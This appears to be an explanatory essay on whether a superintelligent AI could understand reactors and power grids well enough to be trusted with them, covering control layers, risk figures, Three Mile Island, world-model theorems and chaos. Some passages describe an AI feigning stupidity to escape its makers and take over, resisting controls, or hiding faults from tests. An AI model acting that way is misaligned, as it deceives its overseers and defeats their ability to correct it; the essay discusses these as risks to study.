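# Could a superintelligent system understand the world well enough to be trusted with critical infrastructure?

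## What it means to trust an AI with a hazardous plant

Governments class reactors, chemical works, large dams and power grids as critical infrastructure, the assets and systems that a society needs for its health, safety and economic life. Many of them are also hazardous plants, which means their failure can kill many people or do lasting damage. People run them today with a lot of help from automatic systems. Whether a far more capable AI could take over depends partly on how well it understands the many things that can go wrong, and partly on whether people can trust it.

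Suppose a developer offers the owner of a nuclear power station an AI system that has beaten every operator at the station on the training simulator, in both ordinary running and rehearsed emergencies. The utility could use the system only to advise the crew. Or it could let the system adjust pumps and valves, run the control room while a person watches, decide by itself when to shut the reactor down, or direct the response after something has broken. These options give the system very different kinds of authority, and good simulator scores support some of them much better than others.

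### Superintelligence, and how near it is

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work but remains subject to physical law. It would read engineering drawings, compare thousands of sensor traces and work out what an odd pressure reading implies better than any engineer could. It would still get its information through sensors and have to wait for water to heat and valves to move. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, includes a similar limit in its definition of "powerful AI". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can control equipment through a computer and can work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but the pace at which the physical world responds may hold it back. A superintelligence could also be wrong about a plant, and a human engineer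 could not reliably say in which direction.

At the end of November 2026 no publicly known system meets that definition, though in some fields the best systems now match or surpass the best people. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced" him near the end, and that the communities behind the proof-checking software certified the result a day later. The same month, Zvi's weekly survey *AI #196* found AI systems still "remarkably bad" at writing. Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who thinks the remaining gaps are "domain-specific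 know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" and no longer intelligence. Those gaps are large for a nuclear plant, because nobody can repeatedly melt full-size cores to learn how they melt. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) cites experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, while Zvi's survey from the previous week, *AI #195*, held that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

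### Control comes in layers

Several layers of control run a reactor, each with a different job. The most basic is routine regulation. An automatic loop measures a quantity, such as the water level in a steam generator (the vessel where hot reactor water boils a separate supply to drive the turbine), compares it with the target, moves a valve to reduce the difference, and repeats. Engineers call this feedback control, and the devices that do it can be very simple.

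Operators set the targets for the control loops. They raise and lower power, choose which pump to take out for repair, judge what an alarm means and pick the written procedure that fits. They have minutes or hours for most of this.

The protection system is equipment separate from both. It shuts the plant down when a measured quantity crosses a limit, regardless of commands from the controller, which is the person, device or AI that reads the plant's sensors and decides what the plant does. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, several channels measure the same quantity independently. When enough of them show it past the limit, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction. None of this requires a diagnosis or a forecast. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*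 (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports that Canada's targets are for a reactor's safety systems to fail fewer than once in every 1,000 times they are needed, and for a reactor to fail to shut down fewer than once in every 100,000 times it needs to.

A reactor remains dangerous after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. If the cooling then fails, the crew begins emergency response. They may have to improvise supplies of water and electricity, or decide whether to release steam that may be radioactive from the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency published a report in 2014 on what its member countries had learned about such decisions and how on-site management has to change as an accident becomes severe. Training slides from an ICTP-IAEA workshop describe the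 whole sequence as levels of defence, each of which takes over when the one before it fails. The first levels prevent and control abnormal operation, and later ones deal with the accidents that designers planned for and then with worse ones.

A power grid is arranged in much the same way. Generators adjust their output automatically as the grid's frequency drifts, dispatchers choose which stations run, relays disconnect lines that carry too much current, and crews restart the network after a blackout.

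An offer to "put the AI in control" means little until someone specifies which layer of the plant's control system it would run. If the AI only adjusts valves within limits enforced by a separate protection system, it will usually do no worse than trip the reactor and cost the utility a few days of sales. But if it can also change those limits or switch off the equipment that enforces them, it could cause the accident the protection system is meant to prevent.

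*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes matching an AI's authority to the task. The paper covers infrastructure generally, where AI already does monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support. The AI would act alone on jobs that people are too slow to do, such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds. It would also handle steady operation, under a supervisor who could take over. A person would have to approve high-consequence steps such as restoring service, and in a crisis people would set the goals and limits within which the AI works. The AI would therefore have less authority as the situation became less familiar. A utility that bought the AI for its superior judgement in emergencies would want the opposite. Which approach is right depends on what the AI could know about an emergency that nobody has seen before.

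### Three ways of not knowing

State uncertainty means not knowing exactly what condition the system is in now. In 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania knew what an open relief valve does, but did not realise that one had stuck open, because the light on their panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. Better sensors help reduce this uncertainty, and so does better inference from existing sensors. But in a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so even a tiny remaining error eventually spoils a forecast.

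Model uncertainty means not knowing whether one's description of how a system works is right. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps. The seals may leak if they lose cooling, and analysts have to make assumptions about how they would fail. A controller could know every temperature in the pump precisely and still not know how fast the water would escape. The guidance also lists digital instrumentation and control, whose failure modes engineers do not fully understand. An AI controller would be an unusually complicated digital control system, so it would add to the plant's model uncertainty even as it reduced other kinds of uncertainty.

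Analysts distinguish this from the simpler problem of parameter uncertainty, where everyone accepts the model but not the numbers that go into it. For example, it is hard to estimate how often a certain pump fails to start, because failures are rare, records are sparse, and a maintenance log may not show whether a fault would have stopped the pump from doing its job in an accident.

Completeness uncertainty comes from factors that the model omits. Analysts may deliberately leave out some of these, such as the fires that an earthquake could start, because they have limited resources or think the contribution to risk is negligible. Other factors are missing because nobody has recognised them. A model that leaves out a cause of failure is a wrong model, so it makes sense to regard completeness uncertainty as the part of model uncertainty that is hardest to see from inside the model, although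 Drouin and colleagues give it a category of its own. Where analysts know of a gap, they can run a deliberately pessimistic calculation to check that it cannot matter much. For gaps nobody knows about, the guidance relies on safety margins, several lines of defence and continued monitoring of the plant, because no analysis will do.

The utility's simulator has the same limitation. An AI can get a perfect score on it without being tested on any failure that the simulator's builders left out.

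### What a risk figure claims

Regulators need some way to say how safe is safe enough, and for reactors much of the work falls to probabilistic risk assessment. This is an estimate of accident frequency built up from listed initiating events and equipment failure rates. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the procedure. Analysts choose an outcome to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the core, and list the events that could start a sequence leading to it, such as a broken pipe. They estimate how often each event happens. An event tree then traces how the plant might respond, and fault trees work out which combinations of broken parts would disable each system. Human error gets its own probabilities, which depend on training, procedures and the conditions that the crew would face. The arithmetic at the end is simple:

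core-damage frequency = sum over all initiating events of (frequency of the event × probability that it leads to core damage)

An invented example shows how much a risk estimate can depend on assuming that failures are independent. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, each of its two backup diesel generators fails on one demand in 100, and the crew fails to restore power in time on one occasion in 10. If the diesels fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 demands, and this sequence damages the core about once in two million years. Now suppose that one diesel failure in 20 has a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel. Core damage then occurs about once in 340,000 years, roughly six times as often, though each diesel is as reliable as before. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault that disables several supposedly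 independent parts or plants together.

The results are expressed per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. According to Gordon and colleagues, the regulators of China, South Korea, Romania and Slovenia set an objective of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones. The Netherlands sets one in a million. The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no figure.

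If a reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, its risk over 60 years is about 0.6 per cent. For a fleet of 400 reactors, roughly what the world has, the same annual risk means one damaged core every 25 years on average. At one in 100,000, the average is one every 250 years. Core damage does not always cause a disaster outside the plant, and separate, less certain calculations cover how much radioactive material would get out and whom it would harm.

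Analysts derive such a figure from models rather than from accident counts. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), answering questions that Fukushima had raised about the method, describe it as essentially an exercise in modelling systems. Before the first large study of American reactors, in 1975, specialists believed that core damage would happen about once in 100 million reactor-years, according to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. The study's best estimate was once in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5,000 times as often. Designers had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but small leaks and ordinary disturbances turned out to contribute more to the risk. A later review group could not say whether the new estimate was too high or too low.

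An AI in the control room would change the inputs to the plant's risk calculation in ways that are hard to estimate. It might prevent many human errors, but it might also disturb the plant more often. If the shutdown function fails once in 100,000 demands and the plant needs it once a year, a failed shutdown would be expected once in 100,000 years. If the AI's disturbances meant the plant needed ten shutdowns a year, one would be expected every 10,000 years. Analysts would also need a failure rate for the AI itself, and no superintelligence has an operating record from which to estimate one.

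### Three questions in one

The question of whether a superintelligence could understand the world well enough to be trusted with a plant combines three questions. The first is whether the system can know enough, given everything that might happen in and around the plant. The second is whether safe control requires that much knowledge, since a control rod can shut down a reactor just by falling into place. The third is whether anyone could establish that the system is safe. This is a question of assurance, which means the evidence and argument offered to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Answering yes to one question settles little about the others. For example, an AI might know everything it needs to, but its owners might have no way to confirm that.

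People who have thought about the problem tend towards one of four positions:

- A superintelligence could know enough, because a plant is a finite machine that obeys known physics and most human ignorance about it is curable.
- No intelligence could know enough, because some of what matters is unpredictable in principle or lies outside any model.
- Safe control needs only partial knowledge, because feedback, margins and protection systems can keep a plant within bounds without foreseeing its future.
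- Knowledge does not establish trustworthiness, because a system can understand a plant completely and still act in ways that its owners did not intend and could not have detected.

Sharma and Pursiainen come close to the second view when they argue that surprise in a crisis reflects "structural uncertainty", which more advanced technology will not remove. Statements from developers of the most capable systems can be used to support the fourth. Amodei says training an AI is more like growing something than building it, and warns that a fault may arise in training and go undetected in tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats superintelligence as still to come and accepts that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims match what people intend, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

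Some of these positions are compatible. An engineer can believe both that nobody will ever foresee every failure and that a plant can be safe without that foresight. The separate protection system makes sense only to someone who believes something like this.

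## The case that a superintelligence could know enough

The idea that a good enough mind could foresee everything is much older than computers. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single moment, and could do calculations with all of it. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Laplace used this example to explain why people need probability. He thought that all events follow laws, and that people attribute events to chance only because they don't know the causes. He saw a little of this intelligence's power in human astronomy, but he expected the human mind to always remain infinitely far from matching it.

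The modern claim is that a system could know enough to run a power station without the complete knowledge of the universe that Laplace imagined. A reactor is a finite machine, built from drawings and from materials whose properties have been measured. Most of what its operators don't know about it on a given day is recorded in a sensor trace, a maintenance log, a textbook or another plant's accident report. On this view, a system that could take in all of these and reason well about them would know what matters.

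The first nuclear reactor is a good example of how far such knowledge can go. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. The reaction would grow if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, was above 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach this point between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. When the team ran the pile, k rose to 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut it down 28 minutes later. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, from the fragments of split atoms. If the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

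Enrico Fermi could predict how the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, would behave before it had ever run because he understood the atoms in it. Someone without that understanding who added bricks and watched the neutron counter could have caused a disaster. Proponents expect a superintelligence to make the same kind of prediction for far more complicated plants. But the pile had no cooling system, ageing valves or shift crew, so Fermi had much less to understand.

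### Headroom above human ability

Human ability probably falls short of the best that is physically possible, a gap that writers on AI call "headroom". Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, lists several constraints on the human brain that are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, brain tissue uses a lot of energy, nerve signals are slow, and wiring takes up a growing share of a brain as it gets bigger. The benefits of extra intelligence must tail off somewhere, but it would be a strange coincidence if they did so right at the limits set by human anatomy.

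The benefits of greater intelligence don't seem to level off within the human range. Sotala cites a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. About 1 per cent of the general population had earned a patent. In the study's top-1-per-cent group, 3.8 per cent of the bottom quarter and 7.5 per cent of the top quarter had done so, as had 19 per cent of a group selected as one in 10,000. Earning patents is a poor proxy for diagnosing a faulty reactor, and clever people also tend to get better schooling and jobs, which may explain some of the difference.

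An AI would have several advantages in a control room. Sotala reports that the psychologist Gary Klein found people's mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory can hold no more. Computer models already handle thousands of variables. An AI could also follow several lines of inquiry at once, with one process tracing an odd vibration, another checking whether a sensor had drifted, and a third monitoring the whole plant. A human crew can divide the work too, but its members have to talk to each other to share what they find. And an AI could know the plant's metallurgy, chemistry, electrical design and repair history, while at most stations no single person knows all four.

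Small improvements in reasoning may make predictions much more accurate. In a forecasting tournament that Sotala describes, the best amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other entrants predicted them 100 days ahead. They could spend only a few hours a day on forecasting, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else.

Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim about how much a mind can learn from its data. In his short story *That Alien Message*, the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. Astronomers arrange the first 4,194,304 bits as a grid. A second grid comes ten years later, and then a third. By then, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the universe that sent the message, from what amounts to three frames of video. Yudkowsky argues that human scientists, even Einstein,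 come nowhere near using their observations efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

That last claim has drawn criticism, including in the post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* One difficulty is that a constant downward pull fits three frames of a falling apple just as well as curved spacetime does, and is a far simpler theory. A mind might list general relativity among its hypotheses and still have no reason to act on it. Having the right explanation somewhere on a very long list isn't much use to a plant operator.

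The story is more helpful on what limits inference. On average, one yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. So if a plant could be in any of a million equally likely fault states, 20 perfectly chosen observations could in principle identify the right one, since 2^20 is a little over a million. Real plants have thousands of sensors, but even a superintelligence can't learn anything about a quantity from observations that are uncorrelated with it.

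There is also a respectable argument that there is little room to improve on human thinking, which Yudkowsky sets out before rejecting it. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each further step of improvement, so results grow only with the logarithm of the effort, and going from a thousand units of thought to a million would only double the result. Yudkowsky replies that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, though he admits that this is a drastic simplification. Since 2013, AI systems have passed the best people at enough kinds of reasoning to make a low ceiling on pure thought look unlikely. A low ceiling on learning about a particular plant is harder to dismiss. Sotala accepts that expertise needs feedback, and that physics would probably need new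 experiments. A system running a reactor would get almost no feedback on how the core melts, even though it would get constant feedback on how the valves respond.

The room for improvement is measured against human performance, so a system could be a hundred times better than the best crew at foreseeing accidents and still miss one that matters.

### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

The accident at Three Mile Island is probably the best historical case for the view that human ignorance about plants can be remedied. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should. The control rods dropped into the core about eight seconds into the accident. Some five seconds later, the pressure had fallen far enough that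 the valve should have closed, and a lamp on the control panel went out. The valve had stuck open, but the lamp showed only whether the valve had been commanded to open or close. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the lack of a true position indicator among the accident's root causes.

After two minutes, the falling pressure started the emergency pumps, which forced extra water into the circuit. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the circuit's pressure steady. They had been trained to avoid filling it completely, because without its cushion of steam, pressure becomes hard to control. At around four and a half minutes, they cut back the emergency water.

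The crew had no gauge for the water level over the core. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the designers had seen no need for one because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The crew wrongly assumed that a high level in the pressuriser meant plenty of water in the core. Steam was escaping at the top of the pressuriser and, from about the sixth minute, water elsewhere in the circuit was beginning to boil. The steam pockets pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level could rise while the circuit as a whole was losing water.

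Several available readings pointed to the leak:

- Pressure and temperature. At about 305°C, water boils once the pressure drops to roughly 93 bar, around 60 per cent of what the plant normally ran at. The crew had gauges for both quantities and could have looked up the boiling point in a table.
- The drain tank. Steam from the relief valve went into a tank in the containment building. A valve that had opened for ten seconds could not have filled it, but at about 15 minutes the tank's safety disc burst under the pressure. Its gauge was on a panel behind the main one.
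- The containment floor. At about 11 minutes an alarm showed that water was collecting in the sump.
- The pipe below the relief valve. After about 25 minutes a computer printout put its temperature at some 140°C. A procedure treated anything above 93°C as a sign of an open valve, but the valve had already been leaking before the accident and the crew were used to a hot pipe.

A made-up calculation shows how these clues combine. Suppose a relief valve sticks once in every 50 openings, so the odds are 49 to 1 against its being stuck. Suppose also that falling pressure with a rising pressuriser level is ten times as likely if the valve is stuck as if it is closed, that a burst disc is 20 times as likely, and that a hot pipe is only three times as likely, because the pipe often ran hot. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 600, making them about 12 to 1 that the valve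 is stuck. Someone who knew how the lamp was wired would ignore it, because it would be dark in either case.

Records of earlier incidents would also have helped. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the pressuriser level rose there too. The operators found the valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was not damaged. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded earlier warnings that crews needed clear instructions for such events. An AI that had read every incident report from every similar plant would have suspected a stuck valve from the start.

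The main coolant pumps at Three Mile Island were shaking because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water, so the crew turned them off in two stages, about 73 and 100 minutes into the accident. Soon afterwards, the water began to fall below the top of the core. The leak continued until someone closed a second valve in the same line at about 142 minutes. A reasoner who had put the clues together at minute 15 would have had almost an hour and a half to restore the water before the core was exposed.

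So better inference could very probably have prevented the meltdown. But a shift supervisor who had just arrived worked out what was wrong by looking at the readings afresh, so the accident is evidence for the value of attention and memory more than for that of superhuman genius. The four important readings are also easy to pick out in hindsight, but the operators had more than a hundred alarms going off. They misjudged the water level because their model of the plant was wrong, and the training simulator had the same flaw. It could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level with falling pressure. An AI that had learned the plant from that simulator might have made the same mistake with more confidence, though one that reasoned from the physics of boiling water would not. The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker conclusion from the same accident. His theory of normal accidents holds that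 some plants are too complex and tightly connected for anyone to avoid every such failure.

### What the world-model theorems prove

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, bears on a concern sceptics sometimes raise, that an AI may have learned only surface patterns and have no idea how a plant works. Richens and Everitt studied an agent that observes some variables and then makes a decision, in an environment where variables can be forced to take new values regardless of what normally causes them. They proved that if the agent's regret, the amount by which its result falls short of the best possible one, stays small across a large family of such changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, including which variables influence which others and how strongly.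 If the agent has no regret, the reconstruction is exact.

The lamp at Three Mile Island shows why this should be so. In normal operation the lamp goes out when the valve closes, so an agent that had learned only this pattern could decide well by relying on the lamp. But if the valve jams open, the lamp still goes out. An agent that still decides well must in some form have learned that the command controls both the lamp and the valve, and that the valve has no effect on the lamp. With enough tests of this kind, the whole wiring can be worked out from the agent's choices.

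The theorem rests on some strong assumptions. The best decision has to differ from one version of the environment to another, because otherwise the agent could do well without learning anything. The agent's decision also must not alter the environmental variables that determine its payoff. A system that diagnoses faults might satisfy that second condition, but one that opens valves does not.

Richens, Abel and colleagues dealt with agents that act on their environment in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their agent can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. Suppose one asks it to choose between two bets: that a valve will stick at most three times in the next 100 openings, or that it will stick more often. Raise the number from three to four, then five, and so on. A competent agent will switch from one bet to the other near the number of failures it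 should expect, which gives away its estimate of how often the valve sticks. Repeating this for every action and state yields a complete model of what follows what. The guarantee is:

error in the recovered probability ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here p is the true probability of an outcome, n is the number of steps in the hardest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible rate. The longer the goals an agent can handle and the less often it fails, the more accurate its model must be. An agent that only looks one step ahead doesn't need to have a model.

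The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare failures, which matter most in a reactor. For an agent that handles goals of 1,001 steps with δ at 0.1, the formula gives the failure rate of a valve that fails once in 100 openings to within about half a percentage point. If the valve fails once in 10,000 openings, the error could be as large as about one in 2,100, nearly five times the rate itself. The agent may well know the true rate, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment and that the rules never change. At Three Mile Island nobody could see the water level in the core, and in any plant corrosion changes how the equipment behaves over time.

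So the theorems support part of the case. An AI that copes well with a wide range of faults at a plant can't be relying on surface patterns alone. But engineers would first have to show that it copes, and a simulator that lacks certain faults can't show that it copes with those. They also couldn't tell from the agent's model of the plant what it would do with that knowledge. Knowing how valves stick would help an agent trying to cool the core or one trying to damage it. This is built into the 2025 result, which assumes that the agent is good at whatever goal someone gives it.

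### The reply to chaos

The most common objection is that forecasts of a chaotic system eventually fail, however clever the forecaster. Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty accumulates until "further computational power doesn't help you" and that this limits intelligence itself.

Defenders of the case reply that the argument from chaos would also rule out much of what people have already done. In its simplest form, the argument holds that plans need predictions, that chaotic systems defeat prediction, and that such systems are everywhere, so a superintelligence could not achieve much more than people do. These premises would apply equally to people, who have nevertheless put men on the Moon and kept power grids running through storms that nobody could forecast a month ahead. People build for whatever weather may come, and they can sometimes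 remove the chaos. A double pendulum swings unpredictably when left alone, but shaking its pivot fast enough will hold it upright. People can also become skilled at pinball, although it is so chaotic that a forecast fails after a few bounces.

To apply this objection to a superintelligence, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world and that what remains is noise. Nobody has shown this. The argument would also have to allow for further advances in human science, which almost everyone expects. Sotala points out that what counts as predictable has changed before. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory of the atmosphere and the instruments to apply it.

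This is a good reply to the claim that chaos makes superintelligence impossible or useless, but a weaker argument that a superintelligence would know *enough*. A lack of proof that few regularities remain to be found is not evidence that many do. People also learned to build bridges and Moon rockets partly from collapses and explosions, and the owner of a nuclear power station would want to avoid learning that way. Sotala, too, accepts that no AI could make a single plan covering every possibility, and expects an AI's advantage to come from reacting faster and better as events unfold.

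### From knowing to controlling

Sotala and Yudkowsky make the strongest claims here about what a superintelligence could know, but neither concludes that a system which understands a plant better than its crew should run it. The natural argument for that conclusion is that crews cause accidents through errors of understanding, and the AI would make fewer of them, so the plant would be safer. Sotala's paper is about whether an AI could become capable enough to take control of the world before anyone could react, and he considers a takeover within days or weeks plausible.

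Yudkowsky flatly rejects the step from understanding to trust. In *That Alien Message*, clever humans stand in for an AI and slow-witted aliens for its makers. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and take over within three of the aliens' days. He writes in a footnote to his 2013 paper that whether an AI's great power is good or bad depends strictly on its goals. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls nuclear power plants "dramatically simpler to manage than smarter-than-human AI". If a plant explodes, it argues, people elsewhere can learn from the accident, while a superintelligence that turned against people might leave nobody to learn.

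The argument for handing over control therefore also needs the premise that the system will use what it knows to keep the plant safe. To justify that premise, people would need to understand the system about as well as Fermi understood uranium when he confidently pulled the last control rod out of his reactor. Yudkowsky says that nobody understands thinking machines that well, and that a thinking machine, unlike uranium, might resist its controls.

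## The case that no intelligence could know enough

*Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), a blog post on the limits of intelligence, divides Laplace's perfect forecast into laws, data and computing, and sceptics have found reasons to doubt each. Chaos makes any real data inadequate, some processes may allow no shortcut through the computing, and the most complicated systems may follow no laws that anyone could write down. Even a forecaster with all three would face a further limit, because it is part of the world it describes. The post leaves open whether limits like these prove that no such intelligence could exist.

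A limit on knowledge matters for running a plant only if it affects something the controller has to know. A reactor core, a national grid and the people around them differ greatly in this respect.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a system with unlimited intelligence and computing power, bound only by physics. Any limit on this system also applies to weaker ones. They set aside whether exact knowledge of the present would determine the future, because nobody ever has it. Instruments have finite precision, computers round numbers, outside forces interfere, and heat makes atoms move randomly. In most systems the resulting errors stay small, but in a chaotic one they soon grow large enough to make the forecast useless.

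A short calculation shows how far ahead a forecast can reach. Call the initial error d₀ and its growth rate λ. After a time t the error is d₀ × exp(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches D, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = ln(D / d₀) / λ

In a chaotic system, the forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even large gains in precision extend it only modestly. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable error has to cut it to a millionth of the tolerable error to see twice as far ahead.

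AI Impacts illustrates this with a simplified pinball table, on which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. The discs have a radius of 2 cm and stand 5 cm apart. Suppose two balls start on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They hit the curved disc at slightly different points and leave at slightly different angles, so the gap between them widens before the next bounce. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least twice the distance between the discs divided by their radius, which is 2 × 5 / 2, or 5. An error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could be heading for the centre of a disc while the other misses it.

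The horizon formula gives these results for different starting errors:

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the size of an atom | 11.9 |

Each row requires measurements a thousand times more precise than the row above and adds only about four bounces. A fourth row would not help, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely than in the third row would make its velocity less certain.

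AI forecasters can do surprisingly well within this limit. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 fairly simple chaotic systems and found that the best stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. An error grows some 26 billion times over 24 Lyapunov times, so by the formula, such forecasts are possible only if the data are extremely clean. A plant sensor accurate to one part in 1,000 would allow forecasts of about seven Lyapunov times. The blog post *How chaotic is chaos?* argues that even a model trained to an error of one in 100 million cannot forecast a chaotic system accurately much beyond one Lyapunov time. That seems too pessimistic, since by the formula such an error takes about 18 Lyapunov times to reach full size, though a learned model may also add a new error at every step.

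For turbulent fluids the formula may be too generous. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so the smaller an error is, the faster it grows, and each improvement in measurement buys less time than the one before. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that there seems to be a fixed horizon for fluids, however small the initial uncertainty. For the atmosphere it is roughly two weeks, according to simulations described by Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*

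Heninger and Johnson concede that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable. Nobody can say where a pinball will be after 20 bounces, but someone who has watched 10,000 games can say how often the ball drops out on the left. Such statistical predictions fail when the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time, or when the system can settle into any of several long-run patterns, depending on how it starts. Some regularities survive even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid's energy divides between large and small eddies.

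Chaos does little to make a working reactor core unpredictable. In most water-cooled reactors, a rise in power heats the fuel and the water, which slows the chain reaction, so two slightly different starting states tend to drift together. Even a growing chain reaction isn't chaotic. If Fermi had miscounted the neutrons in his pile by 1 per cent at the start, his forecast would still have been wrong by about 1 per cent half an hour later. The cooling water is turbulent, but engineers need to know only how much heat it carries away on average, not the path of each eddy. Some boiling-water reactors can start to oscillate when power is high and the flow of water is low, so operators avoid those conditions. If a core melts, however, where the molten fuel goes may depend on details that nobody can measure.

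A grid is also well behaved in normal operation, because its generators pull one another into step. But during a spreading blackout, small differences in load can decide which line trips next. A grid depends heavily on conditions outside it, too. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) lists hurricanes, droughts and solar storms among the events that chaos makes hard to predict. Solar storms, which come from turbulence in the Sun's atmosphere, can damage transformers. Earthquakes are hard to predict because seismologists can't see what is happening inside a fault, and because rock breaks quickly. This is largely state uncertainty, which better instruments could reduce. Chaos in the Earth's slowly churning mantle probably takes at least 100,000 years to amplify an error appreciably, so it doesn't prevent forecasts on human timescales.

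People are the least predictable part. According to the same page, errors grow appreciably in less than a second where the brain's neurons behave chaotically, so even a perfect copy of an operator's brain might soon stop matching the original. People aren't wholly unpredictable, since much of what brains do may not be chaotic and some of the chaotic activity has stable statistics. Grid operators routinely forecast the demand of a million households, though they can't forecast whether one tired technician will skip a step tonight.

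Professional pinball players can still keep a ball in play for days, according to a comment under *You can't predict a game of pinball*. AI Impacts itself notes that they do this by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. The 12-bounce limit therefore applies to forecasting, and a controller may not need to forecast that far ahead.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists intrinsic complexity as one of several limits on what a very intelligent system can achieve. He expects that even a very powerful AI would see only marginally further ahead in a chaotic system than people and computers do today, which is what the logarithm in the horizon formula implies. He is still optimistic about what AI could do in fields such as biology, because he thinks the value of extra intelligence varies greatly from task to task.

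AI Impacts reports that Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman went further, arguing that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones, where everyone relies on rules of thumb. Their evidence included Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself hard, many things that people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and the Swedish result might only mean that executives need charisma as well as intelligence.

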